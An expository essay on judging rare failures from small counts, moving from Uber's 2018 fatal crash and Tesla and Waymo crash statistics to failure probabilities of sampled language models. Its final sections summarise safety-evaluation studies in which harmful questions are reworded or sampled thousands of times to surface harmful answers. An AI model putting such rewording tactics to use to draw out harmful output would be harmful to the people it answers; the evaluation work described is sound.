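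The one-sided test seems the better choice here. Three million miles were too few to show that Uber's cars were safer than people, because even at the human rate there was a 96.5% chance of no deaths over that distance. Reserving half of the allowed error for that conclusion therefore serves no purpose. But choosing the one-sided test only after the two-sided test fails to reject parity doubles the chance of rejecting it wrongly. With either test, 3.5% is not a strong result. No rival rate makes this record more than about 11 times as probable as the human rate does, compared with a limit of about 1,500 for Challenger.

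A few months before the crash, Government Technology had asked Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at Duke University, about Uber's first million miles. She yawned and pointed to RAND's figure of 275 million miles. She was right that a million miles was almost no evidence of safety.

### Which fleet to count

The 3.5% figure covers only Uber, but other companies were also testing. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had announced 4 million miles by November 2017 and 8 million eight months later, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo’s Autonomous Cars Have Driven 8 Million Miles on Public Roads*. It had therefore driven about 6 million by the time of the crash. The Robot Report counted 19 companies with permits to test in California, but its figures imply that all of them except Waymo drove well under a million miles there in a year. About 10 million miles is a reasonable guess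 for the whole industry.

The narrowest fleet in the table is the set of cars running the same software version as the car that crashed. Its mileage is illustrative, based on the assumption that Uber had used that version for a week.

| Miles counted | Total | Deaths per 100 million miles | Chance of at least one death at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, same software version | 70,000 | about 1,400 | 0.08% |
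| Uber, all test miles | 3 million | 33 | 3.5% |
| Uber and Waymo | 9 million | 11 | 10% |
| All companies | 10 million | 10 | 11% |

Adding less than a quarter of Waymo's miles raises the chance above 5%. A critic of Uber can therefore reject parity while a defender of self-driving cars keeps it, both using true figures about the same death.

*Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) shows how much the choice of miles can affect an estimated death rate. Four days after the crash, Smith, a NASA engineer, wrote to a system safety mailing list and supposed that the death had happened in California, where driverless cars had covered about 485,000 miles in 2017. The death rate would then be about 200 times the human one. He added that one death was too few to make such a rate reliable. The calculation also attributes the death to the California fleet, which had killed nobody.

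Mayo's reasoning about failures found by searching implies that anyone who singled out Uber because of the death should use the industry's figure of 11%. But Waymo's software was different from Uber's, so Waymo's 6 million safe miles are weak evidence about Uber's cars. The pooled figure helps in judging whether road testing as a whole was more dangerous than ordinary driving, but it is a poor reason to trust Uber.

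The narrowest row can also be defended. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making self-driving cars easier to verify, states that any change to the code invalidates the mileage accumulated before it. Applied strictly, this rule would leave almost every developer with hardly any record, and it would let a company discard a bad record by updating its software. It is safer to name the fleet, the software version and the period before the driving starts.

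According to Fortune (2018), Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, emailed top managers days before the crash to warn that the company's cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that the cars should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles. Because this warning singled out Uber before the death, managers who had read it would naturally count Uber's fleet alone and had no reason to weaken the 3.5% figure by including Waymo's miles.

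### What the investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, could reconstruct the crash from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
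| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, but predicted that she would stay out of the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

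Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the system would not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

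That left the human operator, who had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its operators from two per car to one, and that the unit running the tests had no safety division or formal safety plan.

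After the change in staffing, Uber's cars drove at most about 1.5 million miles with one operator, at 10,000 miles a day. The rest of the record comes from cars with a second person on board, so it is weaker evidence about the risk with one operator. At the death rate for human drivers, the chance of at least one death in 1.5 million miles is 1.8%.

### Why a diagnosis can settle what a count cannot

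The number of deaths alone could not show whether Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers or had been unlucky. But the car's data showed that the software had a defect that would affect anyone it kept reclassifying as they crossed the road, and that in an emergency it relied on an operator whom it did not warn in time. One well-recorded crash is enough to establish this, as one flight was enough to reveal the fault in Ariane 5's guidance units.

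A defect can also make a claimed rate implausible, as the Shuttle's eroded seals did. Suppose that one in a hundred encounters of this kind would end in a death. Uber's cars would then stay within the national rate of one death per 85 million miles only if they had such an encounter no more than once in 850,000 miles, or about once every 85 days for the whole fleet. It is hard to believe that these encounters are so rare on city streets at night.

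The one-in-a-hundred figure is only a guess, though, and Uber's driving record limits how large the true figure can be. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. If they often misread people who were crossing, the operators must have caught nearly every case. The software could also predict a crossing path for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. So the diagnosis doesn't give a death rate. To calculate one, Uber would have needed to record how often the software misjudged a pedestrian's path and how often the operator stepped in.

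Shortcomings found after a crash, such as a missing safety plan, show little about the overall failure rate, because investigators who look closely at any crash will find faults, even at companies whose cars are safer than human drivers. A fault is more informative if engineers can use it to predict what the car will do when the same situation recurs, because they can then test the prediction.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, allowed full braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which is enough time to stop from 45 miles per hour even within the system's braking limits. The claim is Uber's own, but someone could check it by replaying the sensor data. Checking a claim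 that the revised cars had fewer than 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles would have required driving them for over a decade.

### Tesla's figures in 2026

Tesla now has enough collisions to estimate a rate for its current driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still requires an attentive driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's count for North America as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million. With that many collisions, chance alone would move the rate by only about 7% either way. According to Electrek, Tesla puts the average American driver at one major collision per 660,000 miles, which makes its system look eight times as safe.

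Electrek reports that experts have long criticised Tesla for counting crashes differently from the government data it uses as the benchmark in this comparison. Tesla says it calculates the American average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and that it counts every vehicle involved. A car can drive away from such a crash without its airbags deploying, so the benchmark may include collisions less serious than those Tesla calls major. That would make the American rate look too high, but Tesla also acknowledges that many crashes are never reported to the police, which makes the rate look too low.

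Tesla considers its comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct, because the same equipment records both. This removes the differences between vehicles, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on and can take over before a crash. InsideEVs complained that Tesla's older Autopilot reports did not disclose how often drivers had intervened to avoid a hazard. Without that number, nobody can separate the system's record from the drivers' record.

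Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reported on 2 September that Tesla claims 4.1 times fewer crashes in Europe, over 63 million miles in five countries. An EU committee vote was scheduled for 6 October. In Tesla's figures to 26 July, the ratio was 5.2. A drop that large within weeks may mean that the European crash count is still small. zecar advised caution about the earlier figure until regulators or another third party had verified it. In the United States, Senator Markey's office questioned Tesla's safety claims, including one of "85% less crashes", in a 2026 letter to the federal road safety regulator that cited a Reuters investigation from May.

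Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, have a much worse record. They began carrying passengers in June 2025 with human safety monitors on board. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its count of crashes from Tesla's mandatory reports to the regulator. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own safety report gives the average American driver one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often.

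At one crash per 229,000 miles, the fleet should have had about 3.5 crashes. The chance of 14 or more is around 1 in 55,000, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. A difference in definitions might explain it, because companies must report some crashes that are too slight for Tesla to count as minor collisions. A one-sided test at the 5% level would still reject the hypothesis that the fleet crashes at the same rate as the average driver if at least eight of the 14 crashes met Tesla's definition, but not if fewer did.

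## 2020 to 2026: Waymo's crash rates over hundreds of millions of miles

Waymo publishes its mileage, whereas Fortune had to estimate the mileage of Tesla's robotaxis. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. On its safety data hub, the company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It also estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

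| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Most of these counts follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided. The intervals treat the human rates as exactly known.

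If Waymo's cars had serious crashes as often as human drivers do, the chance of their having three or fewer would be about 2 in 10^21. Luck can't explain a gap that large, so anyone who doubts the result has to question the benchmark or the kinds of driving left out.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and excludes freeways. It then adjusts for location, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where taxis find most of their passengers. The benchmark is the average of the human crash rates in each district, weighted by Waymo's share of miles there. The adjustment can be large. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*,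 by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a self-driving service in San Francisco whose commercial launch moved it into areas with an expected crash rate over 30% above the county's.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer.

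The human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo counts every one of its cars that is in a crash. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Some critics object that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo could beat the average without beating a careful driver in a new car. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which compared 25 million Waymo miles with the claims records of recent-model cars and found 90% fewer injury claims. That study accounts for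 the age of the cars but not for drunk driving. Still, careful drivers would need a serious-crash rate below about 15% of the average for the makeup of the benchmark alone to explain Waymo's result.

A driverless taxi also carries one fewer person, and sometimes nobody, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer because the number of passengers can't affect the airbag count.

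### What the intervals cover

Waymo calculates an exact Poisson interval for each crash rate. For serious crashes, the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, compared with a rate of 0.21 for human drivers.

For the percentage reduction, Waymo uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which compares two counts. Suppose its cars have x crashes in m miles at a rate a, while human drivers have y crashes in M miles at a rate h. If both counts follow the Poisson formula, each of the x + y crashes has the same chance of being one of Waymo's:

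q = am / (am + hM).

The number x then follows the binomial formula with x + y trials. The method finds the lowest q at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance and the highest q at which x or fewer would. Each limit converts into a ratio of crash rates:

a/h = q/(1 − q) × M/m.

Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller counts. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval barely changes once the human data cover more than 100 million miles.

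Neither interval accounts for errors in the benchmark or missing records. Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With only three serious crashes, reclassifying a few cases could change the rate considerably, although six serious crashes would still be a 90% reduction.

The figures also combine miles driven on every version of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power and that recent driving makes up most of the total. NHTSA noted that the cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so over 60% of the total has come since about then.

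Waymo's argument about statistical power has become weaker as its fleet has grown. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would support a claim that Waymo matches the human rate. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) said it was driving more than four million miles a week, so it now covers 14 million miles in under four weeks. Injuries of any kind are more common, so they can be compared even sooner. Waymo could therefore publish separate figures for major releases, and it accepts that more mileage makes it possible to study shorter periods.

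### An outside study, and the miles nobody else publishes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had.

The researchers had to decide which crashes a person would have reported. For years, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a car park ramp. The IIHS team removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, then judged each of the remaining 736 by the damage and injuries. They considered 22% serious enough for a person to have reported, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver. At the human rate, those cars would have had about 200. Allowing for chance, the true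 reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 75%, and the researchers' judgement adds more uncertainty. If they should have counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would be only 36%.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited operation in 2024. The Austin sample was too small to show that Waymo was worse there. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes, though this measure differs from the earlier crash rate.

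The IIHS analysis is a useful check on Waymo's, but the two aren't fully independent. Both rely on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily, and Waymo's hub quotes the IIHS research chief under the heading of research partners.

IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving the rest. Zoox's crash rate would be about a quarter of the human rate if it had driven 10 million miles, but two and a half times the human rate if it had driven one million. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, say that only Waymo has published enough data for a rigorous comparison, and they urge other developers to do the same. They have an interest in saying so, but IIHS makes the same complaint.

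### Fatal crashes

Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumed no deaths over that distance. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, none of them deemed Waymo's fault.

Waymo's three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. Human drivers have about 21 serious crashes per 100 million miles, far above that interval, so three crashes are enough to show a large reduction in serious injuries. Three fatal crashes over the same mileage would give the same interval but would not show a reduction in deaths, because the national death rate in 2024 was 1.20 per 100 million miles, well inside the interval.

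One of the three fatal collisions appears to be a death in Dallas on 7 August, which shouldn't be counted against these miles because the data end in June and don't cover Dallas. According to CBS News Texas' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police believe an SUV hit a man who had entered the road and knocked him into the opposite lane. Waymo said he struck the left rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

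If the other two collisions happened within the 271.3 million miles, the interval becomes 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. A fleet with 1.20 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would have two or fewer over that distance about 37% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result on deaths alone. To support a rate of at most 1.20 at the 95% level, it would have to reach about 525 million miles without another fatal crash, which would take over a year at four million miles a week.

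The figure of 1.20 is only a rough benchmark, because it counts deaths while Metzger counted collisions. If two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death over the miles of both cars, but a separate tally for each car would record a fatal crash for both. A fleet of average safety could therefore have a fatal-crash rate well above 1.20, so the comparison may be unfair to Waymo. On the other hand, one crash can kill several people. The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has little or no record.

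The number of failures counted can depend on the unit. *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, in which a speeding truck hit two Waymos at an intersection and left one person with life-threatening injuries. If that person died, there would be one death and one fatal crash, but two Waymo vehicles in fatal crashes.

Counting only crashes that were Waymo's fault would reduce its total to zero, but the human figure would also have to exclude crashes that were not the driver's fault, such as when a truck hits a car waiting at a red light. Suppose human drivers were at fault in half of their fatal crashes, and the comparable rate was 0.6 per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would still have a 20% chance of causing no fatal crash in 271.3 million miles.

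Waymo's comparisons ignore fault, which the company calls a legal question. This seems right for a safety measure, since good drivers also avoid crashes that other people's mistakes would cause. Such mistakes caused most of Waymo's recent crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

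Waymo's method can still miss crashes to which its cars contribute. In October 2025, a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. No vehicle hit the Waymo, and Waymo excludes such crashes even on city streets because police data don't list vehicles that weren't hit. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it leaves out a kind of harm that may be more common with a car that tends to stop when its software can't handle a situation.

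### A struck child and the school buses

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports minor injuries. According to Understanding AI, Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph, faster than a human could have. The street's speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away.

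This crash should be one of the seven pedestrian injuries in Waymo's data. Human drivers would have had 93, so removing this one would hardly change the comparison. The crash could still reveal a defect. NHTSA opened an investigation within days and is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time. If it didn't, other Waymos with the same software would probably make the same mistake outside other schools.

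The same mistake did recur with school buses. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. The agency had only one incident, but Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so it concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". That inference from a single failure is sound, because an event that a bystander happens to film is unlikely to be the only one in 100 million miles.

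More violations soon came to light. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that schools recorded 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one case, a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would stop or slow for a school bus, then sometimes proceed while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo said it had updated all of them by 17 November 2025.

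The violations continued, and the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes one case in which human error was also a cause. The car stopped and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly said no, and the car drove past.

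In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a statement in which Waymo said only that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance". This is a claim about a rate, so the later incidents don't contradict it, even if they outnumber the earlier ones. They would refute a claim that the update had eliminated the fault. If Waymo drove four times as far after the update as before and the update halved the rate, two-thirds of the incidents would still come afterwards. To test Waymo's claim, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period.

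Any comparison with human drivers also lacks the number of encounters with school buses. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of illegal passes in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But people also drive most of the cars in Austin, so this doesn't show that they illegally pass buses more often per encounter than Waymo's cars do.

Federal action didn't require a comparison with human drivers, because the fault recurred in a situation that engineers could describe and test. That makes it close to one of Popper's reproducible effects. Waymo's crash rates couldn't be evidence against the fault, because passing a bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. Even 25 passes without an injury would be consistent with an injury risk of up to 11% per pass.

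### Freeways, which the crash rates leave out

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

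This fault also recurred after Waymo tried to fix it. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo paused freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that its cars hadn't hit anything. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that self-driving cars remain safer than people but often can't understand context. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* also quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who welcomed the "firm hand" and called the incidents concerning.

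The 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't resolve the department's concern. Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and its record on city streets is limited evidence about freeways, as Ariane 4's record was about Ariane 5. The three cars near Burlingame are also not three independent failures, because Waymos running the same software may all misread a construction zone in the same way, whereas a human driver's mistake usually puts only one car in it.

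## 2024 to 2026: What a failure probability means for a sampled language model

Copies of a language model with the same settings all have the same chance of answering a given prompt badly, much as Waymo's cars may all misread the same construction zone. A claim of at most one failure per million uses could mean that every prompt carries a tiny risk, or that a few rare prompts cause a failure every time. How to interpret a single failure depends on which is true.

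### Frequencies and propensities

Von Mises called his endless random series a "collective" and held that a probability belongs to the whole series, not to any one member. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek quotes him as saying that "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". Hájek adds that by this standard the phrase is also meaningless for a million people, because a collective is infinite. Defining probability as the frequency among actual cases doesn't solve the single-case problem, because even a fair coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1.

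In 1957 and 1959 Popper proposed propensities partly to make sense of single cases in quantum mechanics, such as one radium atom's chance of decaying within 1,600 years. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, describes propensities as tendencies of an experimental arrangement to produce certain outcomes. The arrangement includes more than the object, so a die's chance of landing on five also depends on how people throw it. Popper first described a propensity as a tendency to produce a limiting frequency, which critics thought returned him to von Mises's frequency theory. He later allowed that it could be a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. Gillies objected that nobody can test a statement about such a propensity, and Sober and others have called the whole account empty because it names a tendency without explaining it.

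Both accounts face the reference class problem. Hájek is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and each of these classes has a different frequency of living to 80, so the frequencies give no single answer for him. Choosing between Uber's test miles and the whole industry's raised the same problem. A propensity theorist has to decide which features of the arrangement to hold fixed. Hájek points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023) that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities, which makes it hard to apply the seemingly natural rule of using every relevant feature.

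### A probability the model computes

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then repeats the process with the new token added to the text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write the probability of a whole response x₁, …, x_T to a prompt c as the product

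p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_(T−1)).

The chance that the prompt leads to a failure is the sum of p(x | c) over every response x that counts as a failure.

The temperature setting changes a language model's token probabilities. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose that at each of three steps there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1, and that the model fails only if it produces the unlikely token all three times. The chance of failure is then one in a million at a temperature of 1, about one in 1,300 at 2, and about one in a trillion at 0.5. A claimed failure rate therefore means little unless the developer states the temperature.

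The failure probability of a sampled language model is an unusually clear case of a propensity. The weights, prompt and settings form a repeatable arrangement that gives each response a probability before anyone samples one. Gillies's objection is weaker here because anyone with access to the model can calculate the probability of a particular response without running a long series of trials. The charge of emptiness is also weaker because the calculation shows where the tendency comes from.

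Computing a response's probability can also disprove a claimed failure rate outright, which no flight or driving record can do. A prompt's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its failing responses, so it can't be smaller than any one of them. If a wrong answer three tokens long has a computed probability of one in 10,000, the claim that this prompt fails at most once in a million samples is false. The tester doesn't need a rejection rule, or even to have seen the model produce that answer. She only has to establish that the answer counts as a failure and that the computation is correct. This rarely works for long responses. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion, so a model could fail every time in slightly different words without the probability of any single response contradicting the claim.

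The software normally generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so they are not entirely random. With the same seed, machine and conditions, the model should produce the same response again. The philosopher David Lewis held that probabilities between 0 and 1 are incompatible with determinism, so on his view a response with a fixed seed has no probability of failure between 0 and 1. The one-in-a-million figure applies when the seed is not fixed, which seems right for a failure rate because users don't choose their seeds.

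### The prompts people actually send

The model supplies the probability of failure for each prompt, but not how often people send it. If a prompt c makes up a share w_c of all uses and fails with probability p_c, the overall failure rate is

p = Σ w_c p_c.

This is the weighted average used earlier for situations, with each prompt treated as its own situation. The reference class problem arises again when choosing each prompt's share, because programmers, schoolchildren and people trying to misuse the model send different prompts.

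In a long conversation, later prompts also depend on the model's earlier responses. The model's failure probability then depends partly on how the user would reply, which the model's own probabilities don't determine.

### Two ways to fail once in a million uses

A model can have an overall failure rate of one in a million because every prompt fails once per million samples, or because one prompt in a million always fails. If each use is an independent draw from the same mix of prompts, counting failures can't distinguish these two cases, but resending the prompt that failed can.

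The table gives the results to expect from 1,000 newly sampled responses to a prompt that has failed once. All four models have an overall failure rate of one in a million.

| How the failures are spread | Average number of repeats | Chance of at least one repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails once per million samples | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One prompt in 1,000 fails once per 1,000 samples | 1 | 63% |
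| One prompt in 10,000 fails once per 100 samples | 10 | over 99.99% |
| One prompt in a million always fails | 1,000 | 100% |

In the last three rows, the remaining prompts never fail. The tester should leave the original failure out of her count, because it was the reason she chose this prompt.

A prompt that has failed is also more dangerous than a typical prompt. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a failure came from prompt c is w_c p_c / p, so the average repeat rate is

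Σ w_c p_c² / Σ w_c p_c.

Suppose one prompt in two million always fails and every other prompt fails once per two million samples. The overall failure rate is one in a million, and a failure is equally likely to have come from either kind of prompt. The probability that a prompt that failed once will fail again is therefore about one half on average, although no individual prompt fails half the time.

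If the original prompt had a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of the failure recurring exactly twice in 1,000 samples would be about one in two million. A tester who sees two recurrences can reject that rate for the prompt. The claim about the overall rate may still be true, because that rate depends on how often people use the prompt, as with Popper's reproducible effects.

If a developer samples the same prompt 1,000 times without another failure, the rule of three implies that the prompt could still fail as often as about three times in 1,000. That is 3,000 times the claimed overall rate of one in a million, so the developer can't use this result to dismiss the original failure as a one-in-a-million accident.

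People may never send a long prompt again in exactly the same words, so it could make up practically none of future use. The failure matters to other users only if similar prompts also cause it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million samples. For its most dangerous rewording, the estimate was 19%.

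The lower figure is uncertain because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, far too few to confirm a rate of one in a million. The 19% is the worst of 25 results, so a typical rewording would change the rate less. But a tester who reruns only the exact prompt could easily miss a much more serious failure that a slightly different wording would produce. Testers should also try rewordings and state which ones they count as the same prompt.

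### Sampling at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, each prompt then either always fails or never fails, so the overall failure rate is the share of uses whose prompt fails. A single failure refutes the claim that that particular prompt is safe, and rerunning it gives no new information.

Some systems give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly differently depending on which pair the computer adds first. A server that processes many users' prompts together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens are almost tied for most likely, the rounding can change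 which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too.

The failure probability then belongs to the model and the server together, just as Popper's probability belonged to the die and the way people throw it. A tester who reruns a prompt 1,000 times on a lightly loaded server may get 1,000 identical responses. She shouldn't count these as 1,000 independent successes, because they may all reflect the same conditions.

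Testing at temperature zero can also hide failures that occur at ordinary settings. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They took one greedy response to each question, then 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy response | Questions with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
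|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged by their greedy responses, but repeated sampling revealed a difference. Greedy testing can also overstate risk. If the greedy response is harmful but has only a 5% chance of being sampled at temperature 1, a test at temperature zero makes the prompt look far worse than it is for most users.

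The last column depends heavily on the automated judge that decided which responses were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless responses, about 63% of questions would appear to produce at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples, even from a model that never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Anyone who uses a judge to measure a very low failure rate needs to know that the judge's error rate is even lower than the failure rate.

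### Estimating rates too low to observe

Three million clean samples of a single prompt would support a failure rate of at most one in a million for that prompt alone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer samples. Most of their methods use importance sampling, in which they sample from an altered distribution q that makes failures more common and then correct for the change. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q:

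Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x), with both sums over failing cases.

Suppose the altered distribution produces failures 10% of the time, and each failure is 100,000 times less probable under the original distribution. The estimated failure rate is then 0.1 × 10^-5, or one in a million, and 100 samples would base that estimate on about ten failures. But the altered distribution may almost never produce some kinds of failure that the original does. Most estimates will then be too low, and this may not be detectable from the samples.

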